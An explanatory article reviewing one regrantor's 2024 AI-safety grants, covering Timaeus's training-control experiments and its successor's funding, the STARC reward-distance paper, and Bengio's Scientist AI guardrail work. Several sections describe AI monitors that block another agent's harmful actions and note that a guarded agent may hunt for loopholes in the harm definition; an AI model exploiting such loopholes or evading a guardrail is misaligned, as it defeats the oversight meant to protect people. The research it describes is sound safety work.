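Their clearest test used small transformers that judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also correctly nested, so a network could score perfectly by counting alone. Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the LLC of the counting solution and of the nesting solution. They then added examples of a kind that made the nesting solution more complex and left the complexity of the counting solution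 about the same. All 100 networks they retrained learned to count.

Steering the network towards nesting worked less well. With examples meant to favour nesting, average accuracy on strings where the two rules give different answers rose from 31% to about 50%. The researchers had planned to do this by making counting more complex, but the LLC fell for both solutions, and fell further for nesting. The experiment shows real control over what a network learns, but in a toy task that doesn't involve deception. Hoogland wrote that the applied work targets biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training.

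Timaeus dropped the jailbreaking project. Hoogland pointed to related work in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) on finding prompts that produce a chosen behaviour. That work has had mixed results in toy models.

Gleave's trust that the team would change course has therefore been only partly tested. Timaeus readily dropped projects when its priorities changed or other people did the work first. It kept working on SLT, and the compression results suggest it had no need to stop.

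### Resolution and the 53-fold return

Resolution launched in June 2026, at first under the name Sequent. Four of its seven founders came from Timaeus and three from AISI, including Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist. They want stronger reasons to believe that a superintelligent AI would be safe than experiments alone can give, and they plan to automate much of the research. SLT is one of several approaches. The founders wrote that it might show when to intervene in a model's training but not what behaviour to aim for.

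The $160 million grant followed in July. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) works out what the early donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors. Manifund credits it with 20% of Resolution's grant:

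$160 million × 20% = $32 million

$32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

$143,000 × 53 ≈ $7.6 million

That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting altogether. But the calculation only compares money raised in different years. It measures how well the 2023 donors anticipated later funders, though those funders also had far more to give by 2026. It doesn't measure whether the research has made AI any safer.

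The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. Manifund considers the 20% share conservative because about half the founding team came from Timaeus. A 50% share would give a 133-fold return. With a 20% share and only the base grant counted, the return is 36-fold, or about $5.15 million, slightly less than the regranting budget.

Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of its "impact equity" each year, but it leaves out dilution, which shrinks an investor's stake whenever a company issues new shares. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of its equity in each yearly round, the 2023 donors would have kept 0.8³, or about half, of their original stake after the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Their return would then be about 27-fold, or $3.9 million.

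### Gleave's share of the credit

In its 2026 appeal for regranting money, Manifund names the 2023 donors as Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Gleave was not one of them. Timaeus had secured no other funding when it asked for their support, and Hoogland says the money let it start months earlier. Richardson noted in his review that Manifund's regrantors were the first funders of Timaeus, though not the biggest.

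By the time of Gleave's grant, Timaeus had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff and $800,000 secured from Manifund, SFF and two other funds. His $50,000 would have covered about 18 days of the spending in the new proposal. Manifund doesn't say how much Timaeus raised in total in 2024, so its figures don't allow the same calculation for that year. Manifund calls its regrants to Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, "less exciting" than some others because Apollo had already raised $2 million elsewhere. The same reasoning counts against Gleave's grant, though less strongly.

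The grant may still have been useful. Timaeus had money only until January 2025 and no funding for most of its new plans, and in practice it could spend the $50,000 on whatever looked most promising. But Coefficient Giving alone gave it $3.5 million in 2025, and that decision is unlikely to have depended on Gleave's grant. Timaeus would very probably have reached the merger without it.

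## Travel, relocation and career grants in 2024

Gleave's other four grants in the 2024 ledger went to individuals and totaled $52,102. Two paid for researchers to attend conferences, one helped a pair of researchers move to Montreal, and the largest paid Alex Lintz mostly for work that had already ended. The recipients published almost nothing about how they used the money, so most of the evidence comes from papers they worked on.

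### Skalse's paper on comparing reward functions

Joar Skalse, then a PhD student at Oxford, got $1,500 to present a paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in Vienna. Skalse's lab had no money for travel. Gleave checked Skalse's estimate of the travel costs and added his own estimate for food and incidentals.

The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function sets how much reward each step gives. Developers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they have a system learn the reward function from people's choices or demonstrations. They then need to know how far the learned function is from the one they intended. Comparing the numbers directly can mislead them, because doubling every reward changes all the numbers but not which behaviour scores best. Two functions with tiny rewards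 of opposite sign are also numerically close, yet they favour opposite behaviour.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, get around this by removing the differences that don't matter before they measure anything. STARC is a family of measures, and the version they tested most works like this:

1. Pick a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as acting at random. For every state and action, work out how much better or worse the action is than following that policy.
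2. Divide the results by their overall size, so that doubling every reward has no effect.
3. Measure the ordinary distance between the two sets of numbers.

The first step uses the formula

c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

R is the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in S′, V is the expected total future reward from a state under the fixed policy, and γ makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the states the action might lead to. The formula removes bonuses that cancel out, such as points a robot gains on entering a room and loses on leaving it. Splitting an action's reward differently between its possible results also doesn't change the output, as long as the average stays the same. Apart from scale, two reward functions that rank all policies identically can differ only in these two ways.

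The main result is a limit on how badly things can go. Let J₁ be a policy's expected total under the true reward function R₁. If the learned function R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ costs at most

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant. If U were 2 and the distance 0.05, the switch could cost at most 10% of the gap between the best and worst possible totals. Skalse and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For any two reward functions, there is some switch that R₂ approves of and that costs at least another constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for safety in this sense, and any other measure with both guarantees must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

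EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), lacks these guarantees. They proved that EPIC limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward function. Skalse and colleagues accept the proof but argue that it limits the wrong quantity, because the bound depends on the size of the rewards and not on the difference in reward between the best and worst policies. EPIC also ignores which moves are possible, so it can rate two reward functions as similar because they share large rewards for impossible moves, even if they disagree about all the possible ones. This is partly because Gleave's team designed EPIC to work without knowledge of the environment, whereas STARC needs at least samples from it.

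In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, STARC's correlation with the actual loss was 0.856, against 0.778 for EPIC. It did less well in a simulated robot-arm task, where it ranked four reward functions correctly by their distance from the true one but estimated one distance at about 0.9 when it was actually zero, probably because of sampling noise. Gleave's reservation about the grant was that such a theoretical paper might never improve safety in practice, and these results don't show whether it will.

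Gleave co-wrote *STARC* with five others, and it is to his credit that he put his name to a criticism of his own metric. In the grant record, he calls it a "good paper that would be exciting to disseminate" but doesn't mention that he co-wrote it, which was the tie most relevant to his praise. He does disclose that he had supervised Skalse on a related project and that Skalse was working as a contractor for FAR.AI on something else. The omission probably did no harm, since the sum was small and anyone who opened the paper would see Gleave's name.

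Skalse later closed the project with a two-word comment, "Final report". The paper existed before the grant, so the money can only have affected who heard about it, and nobody has published evidence of whether it did.

### Kaufmann's conference trip

Max Kaufmann got $1,650 to present a safety paper at ACM FAccT. The conference took place in Rio de Janeiro in June 2024, according to the computer science index dblp's *FAccT 2024* (2024). The grant record doesn't include the paper's title, but it was probably "Visibility into AI Agents", since Kaufmann appears in ACM FAccT's *List of accepted papers* as the third of that paper's twelve authors.

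Gleave saw the trip as a cheap way for an early-career researcher to meet people and get feedback, and for safety research to reach a relevant audience. He thought that an employer should usually pay for such travel, but "bureaucratic issues" had ruled that out. His general view makes sense for a charitable funder, because if donors routinely cover conference travel, employers can stop budgeting for it, and the donations then save employers money without sending anyone extra. The exception is justified only if the employer really had refused to pay, and no details of this are public. ACM FAccT lists Kaufmann as an independent researcher, so Kaufmann may have joined the employer after writing the paper. Neither Kaufmann nor Gleave appears to have reported on the trip.

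### Six person-months in Montreal

Damiano Fornasiere and Pietro Greiner received $10,000 to move to Montreal, where they were about to join Yoshua Bengio's safety team at Mila, Fornasiere as a postdoc and Greiner as a PhD student. They wanted to spend a few months there before their jobs began, while they waited for visas. They explained on the Manifund project page that they couldn't rent an apartment during that time, which made accommodation more expensive. Evan Hubinger had already given them $60,000 through Manifund for a study of agency and empowerment. They reported that this grant had paid for three stays in London to work with researchers at Google DeepMind.

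Gleave called the relocation money "a very leveraged grant" because working in person matters when people start on a new line of research. By his count it bought three more months of that for two people:

3 months × 2 people = 6 person-months

$10,000 ÷ 6 ≈ $1,667 per person-month

This is less than the $6,000 to $9,000 a month Gleave had used for Rager's stipend, but the stipend paid for research time, while the relocation grant paid only for the difference between working in Montreal and working elsewhere. Fornasiere already had a PhD salary, and both could presumably have done some of the work remotely. They might also have paid for a shorter visit themselves. If they would have come a month early anyway, the grant bought four extra person-months at $2,500 each, which is still cheap if being in the same room makes much difference.

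### Scientist AI and Gleave's two objections

Gleave was hesitant about the research they were going to do. Bengio's team was working on what it calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an AI that explains the world without acting in it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to give the probability that a statement is true. The system has no goals of its own. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

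Gleave doubted that the ambitious versions of this approach were tractable. He thought the team's more tractable work, such as its recent preprint on Bayesian oracles, was neat theory but felt like "brushing the hard parts of the safety problem under the rug", for instance by leaving them to the safety specification, which defines what counts as harm. He funded the move anyway because enough other people were excited about the approach and a cheap exploratory grant might help refine it.

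The preprint is Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, and both grant recipients are among its authors. It asks how a guardrail should estimate risk when it doesn't know which theory of the world is true. In the simpler of its two methods, the guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm under that theory. It then picks the theory with the highest product and uses that theory's estimate of harm. Suppose three theories fit the data so far:

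| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.006 |
| B | 30% | 5% | 0.015 |
| C | 10% | 40% | 0.040 |

Averaging over the theories gives a risk of about 6%, but the guardrail uses theory C's estimate of 40%. Bengio and colleagues proved that, with enough independent data, this cautious estimate is never lower than the true risk. The proof assumes that the true theory is one of the candidates. Their second method does not require independent data and uses the highest risk estimate among the more probable theories.

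They tested both methods on a toy problem with ten possible actions, where too large a reward set off an explosion. The simpler method rejected most actions, and so did the other at its most cautious settings. At looser settings, the other method allowed many more explosions.

The paper lists milder versions of both of Gleave's objections among its open problems. The calculation needs a probability for every theory, which is infeasible for anything as complicated as the real world, and the team hoped neural networks could learn to approximate the calculation. The mathematics also treats harm as a yes-or-no variable that someone has already defined. Gleave was right that defining harm is a large part of the difficulty.

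### How Bengio's group has answered

Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is its fullest reply to objections like Gleave's, and argues formally that training a Scientist AI is very unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

The argument relies on two design choices. First, the training data separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people write without imitating them. Second, training never rewards the system for what happens in the world as a result of its answers. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way over many questions. Very few of the possible predictors would do this by chance, and training gives no reason to look for them. The authors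 express this as

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share, before training, of dangerous predictors among predictors with similar accuracy. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

This is a partial answer on tractability. The safety argument no longer requires the predictor's probabilities to be exactly right, as long as its mistakes don't line up in a harmful way. But those numbers are only illustrative, because the paper argues that C and R are small without measuring either. It also lists requirements for a method of sorting claims from facts without supplying the method, and says it would be hard to confirm from a system's behaviour that its training met the second condition. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*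 (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

Bengio and colleagues largely concede the point about the specification. They call the choice of harmful event a "very difficult normative question that we do not resolve here", and add that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that the definition can be imperfect because it only affects the guardrail. Nobody trains the predictor to satisfy it, so training does not push the predictor towards loopholes. The system can also consider several readings of a vague definition and hold back if any of them indicates danger.

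That works reasonably well for a predictor that only answers questions. It works less well when the guardrail must control a separate AI agent, which may well look for loopholes. The 2024 preprint raised this problem, and the 2026 paper leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor for later work. Yet LawZero promotes Scientist AI as the "ideal solution" for monitoring other companies' most advanced systems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio said that the same kind of mathematics can produce an agent with similar guarantees. LawZero has not yet shown how, so Gleave's second objection still applies to the most important uses.

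Fornasiere finished a PhD at the University of Barcelona in 2025 and is now a senior research scientist at LawZero. He works on the mathematics of Scientist AI and on whether language models can tell what situation they are in, and he co-wrote the 2026 paper. Greiner co-wrote the 2025 paper, and a later version of the Bayesian oracle preprint lists Greiner at LawZero too. Greiner did not co-write the 2026 paper and may have since left LawZero.

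Both already had places on Bengio's team when they applied, so the grant probably affected when they arrived, not whether they went. The 2025 paper came out about five months after the grant, and an earlier start in Montreal may have helped them contribute to it. Gleave's doubts about the agenda evidently didn't stop FAR.AI from publishing *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a keynote in which Bengio presented the later work.

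### Paying Lintz for AI Watch

Alex Lintz received $38,952, more than the other three grants combined. From December 2023 to March 2024, Lintz tried to start an AI safety advocacy group tentatively called AI Watch, working unpaid after its funding ran out at the end of 2023. In late March the co-founder moved to another project and Lintz gave up the idea. According to Lintz, another funder recommended a grant in May but couldn't pay it because of legal restrictions on its payments to individuals. Lintz asked Manifund's donors for the same amount.

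The request also covered time to find a new job or project. Lintz planned to write up the lessons of AI Watch, study past advocacy successes such as seat belts, look for co-founders and help start an AI governance forum. The project description, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Funding for AI safety comms strategy & career transition support*, calls the grant "mostly retroactive".

Gleave wrote that he wouldn't generally fund this sort of work retroactively. He would rather people saved enough to live on, or secured funding, before starting an organisation. He made an exception because Lintz had expected the money in good faith and lost it for "somewhat arbitrary reasons out of his control". He also thought Lintz had a good track record and had taken a career risk, and he wanted to give him "more shots on goal".

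AI Watch had already closed, so a payment in the autumn could not change what Lintz did in the spring. Retroactive funding usually gets around this through incentives, because more people will do good work without waiting for a grant if they know that funders will reward it afterwards. Rewarding failed attempts could also encourage founders, since most new organisations fail and a founder who bears the whole loss may not try again. But the incentive only works if people can count on the money, and Gleave told them not to. He was also paying for an attempt rather than a result, which makes it harder to tell a good risk from a bad one.

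A narrower version of the argument is stronger. People often begin work when a funder has all but promised to pay, and they will be less willing to do so if a legal technicality can leave them with nothing. Gleave's grant protected that trust. However, the other funder made its recommendation about two months after AI Watch ended, so that recommendation can't have persuaded Lintz to keep working without pay. Lintz may have had earlier encouragement. Gleave had heard the details of the case, but neither he nor Lintz published them.

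The best case for the grant is probably that it helped fund what Lintz did next, since he could spend payment for past work on later living costs. At Rager's rate, three unpaid months on AI Watch would account for $18,000 to $27,000, leaving roughly $12,000 to $21,000 for his search for something new. By May 2025, IAPS's *Alex Lintz* described him as an independent AI governance researcher and an affiliate of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. He had stayed in the field, but he might well have done so without the grant, since he already had several projects under way when he applied. He doesn't appear to have reported on how he used the time.

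### Local, small and fast

Manifund (2025) later wrote that good regrants are often "local, small & fast". Local means the regrantor found the opportunity through their own network, before the big funders knew of it. Small means the recipient isn't an organisation that has already raised $1 million or more. Fast means the recipient needs the money urgently, and Manifund gives travel as one example.

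All four grants were small. The two conference trips were clearly urgent, and so was the move to Montreal, since the extra months were only useful before the visas came through. Lintz's grant was less clearly urgent, because Lintz had money worries but the work was already over. Skalse's grant was the most local, and for the same reason it had the closest conflict of interest. The Montreal pair had already received money from another regrantor and were joining one of the best-known researchers in AI, so Gleave was not their only route to funding. Lintz's grant was not strictly "local" because another funder had found the opportunity first, but Manifund allows for good opportunities that a larger funder has seen and can't pay for.

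Manifund seems to value these grants highly. In September 2026 it published a list of people it would like as regrantors, with $50,000 each if it could raise $2 million. The list includes Gleave, and Manifund's description of his record mentions only career transition funding and travel expenses for promising young researchers. It omits Timaeus, which received almost as much from him as these four grants combined. The praise is only weak evidence of quality, since Manifund was raising money and said it was happy with nearly all its past regrantors. Manifund didn't say in the list which people had agreed to take part, and Gleave is still marked as inactive on his profile.
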